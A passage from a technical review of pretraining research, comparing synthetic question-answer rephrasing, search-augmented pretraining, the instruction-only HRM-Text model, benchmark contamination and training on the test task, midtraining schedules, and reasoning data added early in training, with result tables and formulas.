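| Textbook-like passages of extracted knowledge | 11.81 |
| Paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Condensed versions | 13.17 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Question-answer pairs | 14.58 |
| Tables, each with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Mathematical word problems with solutions | 15.31 |

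Paraphrasing, which tidies up a page without turning it into questions, achieved about half the gain of question-answer pairs. Question-answer pairs scored about 1.4 points higher than paraphrasing, but tutorials did nearly as well as the pairs, and a different random seed could account for the difference between those two. So the gain may come from clear organisation, which questions are just one way to provide. Niklaus and colleagues also warn that some of the gain may come from the rewritten text resembling the benchmarks. With a better generator, the table format raised scores on SQuAD, a reading test, by nearly 19 points over a good web dataset.

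Removing clutter probably explains part of the FineInstructions gains too. Most of its excerpts come from between 19 and 71 percent of the way through a document, which skips many headers and footers. The MixEval gain was also larger on the smaller collection (13.9 points) than on the larger one (9.0 points), which Nvidia had already filtered for quality. But removing clutter can't explain all of the gain on the larger collection, because the model trained on rephrased documents scored slightly below the one trained on the original web documents there.

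The remaining possible explanation is that knowledge leaked into the training data from Llama-3.3 70B, a much larger model that wrote the examples used to train the pipeline's small models. If so, FineInstructions would partly be distillation, with the teacher's compute left out. Answers must be mostly excerpts, which limits how many facts could get in this way. Niklaus and colleagues also found little benefit from larger generators. For word problems, a 1-billion-parameter generator gave a score of 15.31 and a 27-billion-parameter one gave 14.76, although a 270-million-parameter one gave only 13.80.

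A large model could still help the small ones learn what makes a good question. Selection also matters. On the larger collection, AI graders preferred FineInstructions to web pretraining 63.6 percent of the time with the judge model's filter and 54.9 percent without it. The filter barely changed the MixEval score. AlpacaEval also uses a model as its judge, so some of the lead in preferences may come from selecting the kind of answer that judge models rate highly.

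### What models lose without web text

Patel and colleagues chose not to measure perplexity, a standard score that rises with the average next-token loss, and they concede that ordinary pretraining would probably do better on it. Prioritizing useful responses is sensible, but it makes the method harder to judge, because tests that compare the probabilities of fixed answers disadvantage their models, which write long answers and give short ones a low probability.

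Results on HellaSwag depend a lot on the kind of test. FineInstructions models did much better than web models when they had to write out their choice of ending. Niklaus and colleagues instead tested models on completing the text, and their question and table formats did worse than a good web dataset. They also found that SYNTH averaged 10.03, below the 11.82 of filtered web text, whereas SYNTH's makers, who tested models in a chat format, found it far ahead.

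Mixing in web text may avoid most of this loss. Niklaus and colleagues' models scored 12.32 when trained only on tutorials and 14.30 when trained on tutorials and web text. For lists of frequently asked questions, adding web text raised the score from 13.12 to 14.45, but for word problems it hardly helped. The best mixtures were 60 to 80 percent synthetic. Patel and colleagues didn't try mixing web documents back in, so their results don't show that leaving them out is best.

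Training on a narrow source also limits what a model knows. When the PleIAs team asked their largest SYNTH model about 600 Wikipedia subjects outside its source articles, it declined to answer for 67 percent of them, compared with 20 percent for subjects in the articles. A web-trained model that uses a similar number of parameters per token declined for only 7 percent of the outside subjects, and was more accurate when it did answer. FineInstructions should have less of this problem because it draws on a broad web collection.

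### Search queries inside ordinary documents

*Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) changes the documents less drastically, keeping their text and inserting demonstrations of one skill, how to use a search engine. In a sentence saying that Dante was born in May 1265, for example, a small model might insert a search query just before the date. A program then retrieves web text for the query and inserts it too. The training loss covers the document and the query but not the retrieved text, so the model learns when to search and how to use the results.

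Processing the retrieved text takes up compute. The largest search-trained model, with 3.3 billion parameters, processed 99.8 billion tokens, of which 64.0 billion came from documents. Ponkshe and colleagues gave the ordinary model the same compute, all for documents. They then fine-tuned both models, which Patel and colleagues didn't do, using two mixtures. One followed a standard recipe with some search examples, and the other contained much more search. They tested the fine-tuned models with search on eight sets of factual questions.

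| Parameters | Ordinary pretraining, standard tuning | Search pretraining, standard tuning | Ordinary pretraining, search-heavy tuning | Search pretraining, search-heavy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 16.5% | 22.2% | 22.4% | 26.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 20.4% | 27.8% | 33.1% | 36.0% |
| 3.3 billion | 27.5% | 33.7% | 36.9% | 39.4% |

Search-pretrained models still did better than ordinary models after either kind of tuning. But ordinary models with search-heavy tuning, which used only about 35 million tokens, matched or beat search-pretrained models with standard tuning. For a developer who has to choose one, adding search examples during tuning looks like the better choice. When the researchers allowed only one search per question after search-heavy tuning, the two 3.3-billion-parameter models scored almost the same, 36.9 and 36.8 percent on a slightly different measure.

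The search-trained models also relied more on the retrieved text, even when the researchers had edited it to be false. After search-heavy tuning, the 3.3-billion-parameter search-trained model got 5.0 percent of the factual questions right without search, compared with 15.4 percent for the ordinary model. After standard tuning, it scored 54.2 percent on general language tests, and the ordinary model scored 56.4 percent. When the researchers kept only the two most useful searches in each document, the model scored 56.2 percent on those tests and still got 32.5 percent of the factual questions right with search.

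## HRM-Text: training from scratch on instructions and responses alone

In May 2026 the company Sapient Intelligence pretrained a model, HRM-Text, on existing collections of instructions and responses, without raw web pages. The model has 1 billion parameters and trained on 40 billion unique tokens, or 60 billion counting repeats. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *HRM-Text* that training took 46 hours on 16 GPUs, which costs $1,472 at $2 per GPU-hour. The model scored 60.7 percent on MMLU and 84.5 percent on GSM8K. They estimate that the open models they compared it with took 96 to 432 times as much compute. If that comparison is fair, a developer can skip nearly all of the usual pretraining and still get a model that does these tasks.

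HRM-Text also has an unusual architecture, with two stacks of layers. It passes each token through one stack three times and the other once, then repeats both steps. Each token therefore takes about four times as much computation as in an ordinary network of the same size, or roughly as much as in a 4-billion-parameter model. The architecture explains only part of the result, since a standard Transformer with 1 billion parameters, given the same kind of data, the same objective and the same compute, reached 53.2 percent on MMLU and 75.1 percent on GSM8K.

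### Which tokens count

HRM-Text uses the response-only loss throughout its training. This might matter because a response can be a small share of the tokens. In an invented reading question with 300 tokens of passage and question and a 3-token answer, the answer supplies about 1 percent of a loss that counts every token equally, but all of a response-only loss. Both losses take about the same compute, because the model still has to process the passage.

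Dropping the loss on the instruction also lets HRM-Text process each instruction token using both earlier and later tokens in the instruction. With that loss, the model could look ahead at the token it was supposed to predict. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so if a passage comes before a question, the model processes the passage without knowing the question. HRM-Text can use the question when processing the passage, though it still writes the response from left to right.

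Wang and colleagues tested both changes on the standard Transformer, with compute held fixed. In the table, ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, Winogrande of sentences with a gap to fill with one of two words, BoolQ of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and MATH of contest problems.

| Benchmark | Loss on all tokens | Response-only loss | Response-only loss and two-way attention |
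|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 40.55 | 47.72 | 53.15 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.91 | 62.88 | 74.32 |
| HellaSwag | 32.50 | 41.64 | 47.29 |
| Winogrande | 48.54 | 60.85 | 65.51 |
| BoolQ | 39.94 | 76.57 | 83.58 |
| DROP | 38.24 | 54.24 | 75.30 |
| GSM8K | 48.37 | 69.75 | 75.06 |
| MATH | 35.44 | 47.04 | 48.36 |

The response-only loss added 7 points on MMLU and 21 on GSM8K without extra compute. Two-way attention helped most on DROP, where the model has to find an answer in a passage, and hardly at all on MATH, where the problems are short. This is the pattern to expect if two-way attention helps by letting the model use the question while it processes the passage.

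The model with the loss on all tokens trained on the same kind of question-and-answer data as the others, so the experiment tests which tokens the loss should cover. It doesn't compare instructions with web text, and its results may not carry over there. Many of the instructions in this data come from templates, and a model learns little from predicting the same wording thousands of times. But on a web page, the text before an answer may contain much of what is worth learning.

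The BoolQ result needs particular caution because the score of 39.94 is below the roughly 50 percent expected from random guessing. The model may often have written something other than yes or no, which the grader would count as wrong. It may also have answered no too often, which would lower its score because most BoolQ answers are yes. In either case, much of the 37-point gain from the response-only loss would come from learning to give a usable answer rather than from understanding passages better. The same model scored at chance on Winogrande, which also has two options. Format explains less of the gap on GSM8K, because a model can't get 48 percent of those problems right by guessing, but unfinished or unreadable answers could still account for some of it. Wang and colleagues don't report how many answers the grader failed to read, a count that would help settle this.

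### The open models

The large savings in compute come from a different comparison, with models that other developers had trained on far more text.

| Model | Training compute ($10^{21}$ operations) | MMLU | DROP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 1 | 60.7 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 59.6 | 60.1 | 38.4 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 162 | 58.0 | 45.2 | 77.7 | 48.0 |
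| Olmo 3 7B | 252 | 65.8 | 71.5 | 75.5 | 40.0 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 259 | 67.4 | 49.7 | 78.9 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 432 | 64.5 | 30.8 | 53.0 | 34.2 |

HRM-Text leads on reading and mathematics but trails three of the five models on MMLU, which depends more on stored facts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that broad factual knowledge is more sensitive to a model's size and the breadth of its data.

They took the other models' scores from the original papers where the settings were comparable, and otherwise ran the tests themselves. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) later tested HRM-Text and several competing models under one set of conditions. HRM-Text scored close to its original results, with 58.7 percent on MMLU, 84.8 on GSM8K and 56.0 on MATH. A separate training run with the same pipeline and data, described in *HRM MoE*, also came close, with 83.9 on GSM8K and 55.0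 on MATH.

The other models' scores changed much more. Qwen3.5 2B scored 73.7 on GSM8K instead of 53.0, and 55.7 on MATH instead of 34.2, which cut HRM-Text's lead on MATH from 22 points to 0.3. Ouro 1.4B rose from 22.4 to 51.6 on MATH but fell from 78.9 to 63.5 on GSM8K. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues measured 49.7 on GSM8K for Gemma 3 1B, while Wang and colleagues list only 38.4 for a Gemma 3 model four times its size. The 38.4 is probably the base model's score, before any post-training.

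In the retest, Qwen3.5 4B did worse than Qwen3.5 2B on GSM8K, which suggests that some of its answers also failed because of their format. HRM-Text's scores are probably steadier because it was trained largely on tasks in the style of these tests.

### Practising for the test

Many benchmarks come with a training split, a set of similar questions for developers to train models on. FLAN's original datasets include ARC, BoolQ, DROP, HellaSwag and Winogrande, and a later version added GSM8K with worked solutions. Tasksource, another large source for HRM-Text, collects many of the same public datasets. Wang and colleagues used at most 5,000 documents per task from FLAN and 10,000 from Tasksource, but they don't list the tasks. Unless they removed the benchmark datasets, HRM-Text was trained on questions from the training splits of most of the benchmarks in its results.

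The mathematics data is even closer. One of its main sources is OpenMathInstruct-2, which Nvidia built from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, using a 405-billion-parameter Llama model to write the solutions. The project page, Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text*, lists four passes over the data as the default, which works out to about 15 billion tokens per pass. The group of datasets that includes OpenMathInstruct-2 has 6.8 billion tokens, and the sampling limits keep most of it. By this estimate, around 45 percent of HRM-Text's training was mathematics and reasoning of this kind.

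MMLU has no large training split, but a model can still learn its multiple-choice format from other exams. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues describe HRM-Text's data as dominated by multiple-choice classification tasks.

Larger models wrote much of the other data too. Wang and colleagues label as "synth" the rewritten Wikipedia articles from the SYNTH dataset, the mathematics sets, textbook exercises, and solutions from two collections of reasoning traces. HRM-Text is therefore partly a distilled model. The $1,472 excludes the compute for the teacher models, the other models in the paper's comparisons, and any failed runs.

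Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge of an evaluation to choose training data. Unlike training on the test questions themselves, they consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable. But it makes models hard to compare, because one model may simply have had more practice. They studied 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and fitted the rule

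$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is its pretraining compute, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant $c_e$ marks the compute at which models start to do better than chance, $\alpha$ is how fast they improve beyond that point, and $\epsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal compute.

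That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested them again. The data for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The lead fell to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on both tests. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some rose from chance to well above it. Some model families that had looked clearly better than others also lost their advantage.

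The researchers reproduced the same pattern deliberately. Fine-tuning the older models on the practice data gave them a lead of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K over untuned copies, and giving both groups further practice removed it. In another experiment, newer models had no clear lead on ARC and HellaSwag when the test compared the probabilities of the possible answers. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as MMLU-style multiple choice, the newer models had a large lead. They were better at the format, which memorised test questions could hardly explain.

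HRM-Text is an extreme case, because nearly all of its pretraining was practice at answering questions, and many of those questions resemble the tests. A fairer comparison would first fine-tune Qwen3.5 2B and the other open models on the same data. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Schneider-Kamp and colleagues did this, though it would take little compute. For a 2-billion-parameter model, three passes over the 200 million tokens of mathematics that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used would take about $7\times10^{18}$ operations, less than 1 percent of what HRM-Text took. Someone who can download an open model may therefore get the same skills for much less than $1,472. HRM-Text's saving matters mainly to people who need to train a model from scratch, for instance because they want control over all its data.

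After the shared practice, pretraining compute explained 99 percent of the variation in the 56 models' accuracy on MMLU and 96 percent on GSM8K. This is a reason to expect HRM-Text to fall behind models with a hundred times its compute once they have had the same practice. But the 56 models were conventionally pretrained, and the relationship may not hold for HRM-Text, which never had an ordinary pretraining phase.

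This doesn't make HRM-Text's scores illegitimate. If people want a model for grade-school mathematics, matched training should include practice at grade-school mathematics. But developers use benchmarks to estimate how a model will handle requests they can't foresee, and heavy practice makes a benchmark less reliable for this.

### What the contamination test can detect

Wang and colleagues checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data. They searched for runs of 13 or 20 tokens that a test question shared with the training text, and grouped questions by how much of their text fell inside such runs. They compared the model's score on each group with the score expected from a random sample of the same size. They counted contamination as significant only if the score was more than two standard deviations from that expectation in all four overlapping groups.

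For the 1-billion-parameter model, only DROP met this standard, and only with runs of 13 tokens. Of DROP's 9,536 questions, 2,960 shared at least 80 percent of their text with the training data. HRM-Text scored 85.5 on those questions and 81.1 on the 5,904 with little or no shared text, so leaked text probably explains little of the model's high DROP score.

The check can't detect practice on the same kind of question. A word problem with new names and numbers may share no run of 13 tokens with the GSM8K test, even if it needs the same steps. A paraphrased test question could also go undetected. Where only a handful of questions overlap with the training data, it would be hard for a real effect to reach significance in all four groups. The check is good evidence against large-scale copying of test questions, but it doesn't measure the effect of training on the test task.

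### Not yet an assistant

HRM-Text trained only on instructions and responses, but it is poorly suited to the way people use chatbots. In its model card, *HRM-Text-1B*, Sapient Intelligence warns that the model is "not a chat or instruction-following assistant" and would need further training to become one. For short answers, the company recommends putting two to eight worked examples in the prompt, because the model does noticeably worse without them.

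Users also have to put a tag before each request, as the developers did in training. There are tags for direct answers, step-by-step answers, the style of synthetic data and the style of noisy web text. They work much like the line naming an expert author in the invented forum. With the tags for synthetic data and step-by-step answers, the model can often answer ordinary questions, but Sapient Intelligence says the quality is uneven and lower than that of an instruction-tuned model of similar size.

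A likely reason is that HRM-Text draws heavily on FLAN, which also prepared GPT-3 poorly for customers' requests. In tests by Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, HRM-Text scored lowest of any model on summarising government reports. It also solved none of the programming problems in HumanEval, which is unsurprising because its training data included no code datasets. According to Sapient Intelligence, other developers have since raised its coding scores from low single digits to around 40 to 50 by fine-tuning it on about a billion tokens of code.

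Mimir, a 1.78-billion-parameter model built by Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, keeps HRM-Text's architecture and response-only loss but trains on data closer to general use. Its 161 datasets include conversations, tool use, code and Danish text. The team also turned ordinary documents into tasks, such as continuing a text, filling in missing passages or putting paragraphs in order. Gemma 4 31B generated and checked the synthetic examples.

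The first version took about 8,000 GPU-hours on newer chips, compared with 736 for HRM-Text, and processed about seven times as many tokens. It solved 56.7 percent of the HumanEval problems and was better than HRM-Text at summarising, but its MMLU score of 57.5 percent was slightly below HRM-Text's 58.7. The extra compute seems to have gone into a wider range of skills, though the team didn't test how much each part of the data contributed. Further training on a larger and partly repaired dataset raised MMLU to 67.4 percent and HumanEval to 73.2. So a model can do well on a broader set of tasks without conventional pretraining on web text, but training it cost many times the $1,472 spent on HRM-Text.

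### Chat-only pretraining and SYNTH

Matched pretraining can also work at a far smaller scale if the use is narrow enough. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 8.8 to 29.5 million parameters, intended for small devices such as smartwatches. They used ordinary next-token prediction on 1.485 billion tokens of chat data, then fine-tuned the models on 323 million more. The small model writes the first four to eight words of a reply, and a large model on a server continues from there while the user reads those words.

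When the 28-million-parameter model wrote whole replies, GPT-4o gave them an average of 3.72 out of 5 for qualities such as fluency and coherence. Qwen3-0.6B, which is about 20 times larger, got 4.59. When the small model wrote only the first four words and a larger one finished the reply, the average was between 4.55 and 4.67, depending on the larger model. One of these larger models had to correct four-word openings 3.7 percent of the time and sixteen-word openings 16.4 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues didn't pretrain a model of the same size on web text, so they show that chat data is enough for this job but not that it is better than web text.

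Neither project includes a comparison like the PleIAs team's, in which a model trained on SYNTH beat identical models pretrained on ordinary text and lightly tuned. HRM-Text uses some of the same data, but whereas PleIAs trained its model on written reasoning, Wang and colleagues removed the long reasoning traces so that HRM-Text would reason internally, in its repeated layers.

Like the SYNTH models, Mimir may do worse than conventionally pretrained models on topics its training mixture barely covers, as Schneider-Kamp and colleagues acknowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest using a small model for reasoning and supplying it with facts from a searchable store, but HRM-Text doesn't yet include such a store.

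## When specialised data should enter training

HRM-Text and FineInstructions replaced web text with questions and answers. Most developers keep the web text and add specialised data towards the end of training on it, in the midtraining phase. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice as widespread in leading systems. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the midtraining mixture for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, which includes the GSM8K training problems and 17 billion tokens of FLAN. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), such data serves as a warm-up for later tasks. Developers could also add it from the start, or keep all of it for fine-tuning.

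### Code, mathematics and instructions in web text

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Emmy Liu, Graham Neubig and Chenyan Xiong trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens each. One model of each size was trained only on C4, a collection of web pages. For the others, a specialised dataset replaced part of the web text from some point in training until the end. They then fine-tuned every model on small sets of Python code, GSM8K problems, LIMA's 1,000 examples or science questions, and measured the loss on held-out examples. The table gives the results for 1 billion parameters, averaged over five fine-tuning runs.

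| Added data | Share of mix | Added after (billion tokens) | Python loss | GSM8K loss | LIMA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 |
| Code | 20% | 13 | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.315 |
| Mathematics | 12% | 42 | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.310 |
| FLAN instructions | 5% | 84 | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 |
| General questions and dialogue | 20% | 84 | 2.174 | 0.943 | 3.315 |
| Better web text | 20% | 84 | 2.175 | 0.943 | 3.314 |

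Code and mathematics data each helped in their own domain. A fall of 0.286 in loss means the model gave the correct next token about 33 percent more probability on average ($e^{0.286}\approx1.33$), and a fall of 0.091 means about 10 percent more. Some of the gain on GSM8K is probably practice for the test, because the mathematics data, like HRM-Text's, includes an OpenMathInstruct dataset.

FLAN had almost no effect, even on LIMA, which is consistent with its poor showing against InstructGPT. But the experiment was a weak test of FLAN. Judging by the shares and starting points, the models saw only about 2 billion tokens of it, compared with 23 billion of code and 10 billion of mathematics. General questions and dialogue lowered the LIMA loss from 3.828 to 3.736 in the 160-million-parameter model, but gave no benefit in the 410-million-parameter model.

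The researchers didn't test how many problems the models solved or whether people preferred their answers. InstructGPT's labellers had kept preferring models whose held-out loss was getting worse, so the LIMA column is weak evidence of usefulness. The column also includes the loss on the prompts.

### Measuring the distance to a task

Liu, Neubig and Xiong wanted to predict which data would help. They counted how often each token occurs in two datasets $A$ and $B$, and combined three comparisons of the counts:

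$$\operatorname{prox}(A,B)=0.4\,\cos(A,B)+0.3\,J(A,B)+0.3\,S(A,B)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the token frequencies, and $J$ is the number of distinct tokens found in both datasets divided by the number found in either. $S$ is another measure of how similar the two frequency distributions are, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The proximity advantage of a midtraining mix $M$ for a task $T$ is how much closer it is to the task than web text is:

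$$\operatorname{PA}(M\to T)=\operatorname{prox}(M,T)-\operatorname{prox}(\text{C4},T)$$

With invented values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 for the three comparisons, the proximity is $0.32+0.18+0.21=0.71$. If web text scores 0.55 on the same task, the mix has an advantage of 0.16.

For the 70-million-parameter models, this advantage correlated at 0.87 with the improvement after fine-tuning. The relationship was weaker in larger models. The measure also ignores word order, so it gives a question and a statement made of the same words the same score. And because the researchers scored each mix as a whole, a mix with 95 percent web text could have little advantage.

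In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) varied how much the ordinary pretraining text resembled the task. They pretrained small models on English and Japanese text, with or without some translated sentence pairs, and then fine-tuned all of them on translation. Including the pairs in pretraining lowered the final loss by about 2 percent when Japanese made up 10 percent of the ordinary text, and by about 5 percent when it made up 0.1 percent. Specialised data is therefore more useful in pretraining when the ordinary text contains little that resembles the task.

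### A bound on forgetting

Midtraining also affected how well models still predicted web text after fine-tuning. With mathematics in the mix, the web-text loss after fine-tuning on GSM8K was 3.018 instead of 3.134. Liu, Neubig and Xiong offer an explanation based on where fine-tuning starts. Let $F$ be the amount of forgetting, meaning how much the loss on web text rises during fine-tuning. Let $d$ be how far the loss on the fine-tuning task starts above its lowest possible value. If fine-tuning takes $K$ steps of size $\eta$, then

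$$F\le\eta\Big(L\,d-\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k\cdot h_k\Big)$$

$g_k$ is the gradient of the web-text loss just before step $k$, and $h_k$ is the gradient of the task loss. A gradient points in the direction that increases a loss fastest. The product $g_k\cdot h_k$ is positive when a step that lowers the task loss also lowers the web-text loss, and negative when it raises the web-text loss. A negative product raises the bound. The constant $L$ limits how quickly the web-text gradient can change. The term $L\,d$ is proportional to the distance fine-tuning still has to cover, so if midtraining halves that distance, it halves the term.

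A lower bound on the right permits less forgetting but doesn't guarantee it. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent and smooth losses, and the researchers don't claim these assumptions hold for large language models in general. One of their results fits the explanation poorly. After fine-tuning on Python, the model midtrained on mathematics had the lowest web-text loss (3.057, compared with 3.070 for the one midtrained on code), although midtraining on mathematics had not helped it with Python.

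### Mixing, switching and the learning rate

For the two smallest model sizes, the researchers compared mixing in specialised data with switching to it completely. With 160 million parameters, the Python loss was 2.314 for web text only, 2.219 for a late switch to pure code and 2.134 for the 20 percent mix. After fine-tuning, the switched model was also worse at web text than the model trained on no code before fine-tuning. The switched model had trained on roughly twice as much code as the mixed model, so a lack of code doesn't explain its higher Python loss. But its code training began after 83 billion tokens, compared with 13 billion for the mixed model.

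They then varied the starting point and the share of code together. A mix with 80 percent code gave the lowest loss if it began early, but if it began after 105 billion tokens, it did much worse than a mix with 10 percent. Raising the share didn't make up for a delay. Loss was lowest with 10 percent code starting at 42 billion tokens, higher with 20 percent starting at 63 billion, and highest with 30 percent starting at 84 billion, even though the later mixes contained more code in total. The researchers suggest that models have a "plasticity window", after which they adapt less easily to new kinds of data. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports a related trend, that fine-tuning causes more forgetting the longer pretraining has run.

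The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is another possible explanation. In these experiments it rose during the first tenth of training and then fell to almost zero along a cosine curve. Code added after 13 billion tokens therefore arrived when updates were largest. By 105 billion tokens, the learning rate had fallen to about a tenth of its peak.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested this by holding the amount of specialised data fixed. After pretraining a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, the researchers trained it on 21 billion more, including 2.1 billion tokens of mathematical text. If specialised text makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the whole phase and a fraction $\gamma$ of each batch once it enters, it has to enter when a fraction

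$$1-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}$$

of the phase is over. With $\alpha=0.1$, pure mathematics fills the last tenth of the phase, while a 20 percent mix has to begin halfway through.

When the learning rate fell throughout the phase, mixing in the mathematics data gave a lower loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. With a constant learning rate, saving it for the end gave the lower loss. In all 19 sets of runs, the best schedules kept the learning rate high when the mathematics data entered and lowered it only during the last 10 to 40 percent of the period that included that data. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports a similar pattern in benchmark scores. Using more curated data in the last tenth of training raised scores when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered them with a cosine schedule.

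The cosine schedule may therefore explain most of the advantage of mixing over a full switch, and much of the apparent loss of plasticity. However, Liu, Neubig and Xiong found their differences after fine-tuning, and neither of these newer experiments measured the models at that stage.

### Facts that fine-tuning can't reach

A model can predict a text almost perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a birthday, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a small model on six-sentence biographies of everyone, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it with questions about the other half.

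| What the model read | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography each, then questions | 9.7% |
| Five biographies each in different words, then questions | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders, then questions | 70% |
| Five biographies each in different words and orders, then questions | 96.6% |
| One biography each, mixed with questions from the start | 86.6% |

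The model in the first row could recite the biographies nearly perfectly. The problem remained with larger models, with up to 1,350 passes over the text, and with many different fine-tuning settings.

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out where the model stored the facts. When the model had trained on only one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer almost every time at the word just before the employer's name, but only about 2 percent of the time at earlier words. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding facts, such as the birthday and university, whereas a question supplies only the person's name. When the model had trained on varied and reordered biographies, a probe could identify all six facts as soon as the name appeared.

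Mixing in questions from the start also worked, but four out of five training entries were questions, far more than in any ordinary corpus. The model also learned the answers to the practice questions first and only later connected them to the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying to pass a test. The web already describes well-known people in many ways, so the problem should mostly affect facts that appear once or twice. Rewriting pages before pretraining, as FineInstructions does, is one way to reduce it.

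Later work supports both remedies. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) treats varied wording as crucial for learning facts in a usable form. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025), which used 10,000 invented people, concludes that mixed training teaches knowledge, while two-stage training encourages memorisation.

### Reasoning data from the first token

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia tested early exposure at a more realistic scale. They pretrained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The baseline used web pages, mathematics and code. In the other models, 20 percent of the tokens were questions with worked answers, taken from a small set of 1.2 million long solutions by strong models, a large and varied set of 336 billion tokens, or both. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the small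 set. The two columns average different tests, so scores can't be compared across columns.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, but twice the fine-tuning data | | 34.0 |
| Small set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

After subsequent RL, the baseline averaged 37.9 percent and the model pretrained on both sets averaged 56.7 percent. Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining.

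The results show that a large amount of reasoning data in pretraining is useful, but they don't isolate the effect of its timing. The models with early reasoning data saw about 200 billion tokens of it before fine-tuning, and the baseline never got an equal amount later. The fairest comparison is between the model that saw the small set in both phases and the baseline with twice the fine-tuning data. They differ by only 3.3 points, mostly because of one programming test. The much larger lead of the other two models may come more from the amount and variety of their data than from its timing. The experiment also has no model that received the reasoning data only in the last fifth of pretraining, a case that a developer considering midtraining would want to see tested.

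Post-training also seems to have gone badly for the baseline. It scored 61.7 percent on MMLU after pretraining, 52.1 after fine-tuning and 41.1 after RL, while the model with both sets rose from 65.4 to 72.9. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options gives 25 percent, the fine-tuned baseline scored 15.9, probably because it often failed to finish or to give an answer the grader could read. Early reasoning data may have prevented such failures, which is useful but doesn't make a model better at science.

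### How much, and how early

In the midtraining experiments, the biography experiments and the Nvidia models, fine-tuning worked better when earlier training had prepared for it, and using more specialised data later didn't fully compensate for a lack of preparation. The results don't show a consistent best time to add the data. Mathematics data helped Liu, Neubig and Xiong's models although it was added a third of the way through training, and in the biography experiments varied text worked without any early questions.

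A small amount of specialised data in pretraining can be enough for later RL to build on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models on invented arithmetic problems set in different situations, such as a zoo or a school. One situation appeared in pretraining only in the simplest problems. When these made up at most 0.1 percent of the data, later RL failed to teach the model to solve harder problems in that situation. With 1 percent, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

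Baek and colleagues found that the best way to add specialised data to pretraining depends on how much of it exists. They mixed 300 million tokens of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs into 200 billion tokens of pretraining, repeating them many times, and then fine-tuned on the same data. This lowered the loss by only 0.8 to 2.0 percent compared with fine-tuning alone. But the mixed models needed 1.4 to 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens to match the best models that saw the specialised data only in fine-tuning, and accuracy on a multiple-choice version of MATH rose by up to 6 points. With only 30 million tokens of music, repeating the data from the start led to overfitting in long runs, and adding it in the last tenth of pretraining worked better.

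*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of timing. Its models were trained on each piece of music data exactly once, either during pretraining or in a separate phase afterwards. Saving all the music data for the later phase gave the lowest loss on music immediately after that phase. But after further fine-tuning on chemistry, models trained on some of the music data early retained it better. Early exposure to FLAN also improved retention, though those models were trained on more FLAN data in total. A developer who ships a finished model may therefore do best to save scarce data for last, while one who expects others to fine-tune the model has a reason to include some of it earlier.

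## Keeping ordinary text but changing the objective: rewarding useful thought

The experiments on timing kept next-token prediction and changed the data, but a developer can also keep ordinary documents and change what the model is rewarded for. Many deployed models write a chain of thought before they answer, whereas in ordinary pretraining a model must predict each token immediately. Several methods from 2025 let the model think first, then use the document to judge whether the thought was useful. These methods don't need human rankings or problems with known answers, so developers could in principle run RL on almost any text.

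### A reward for thoughts that help

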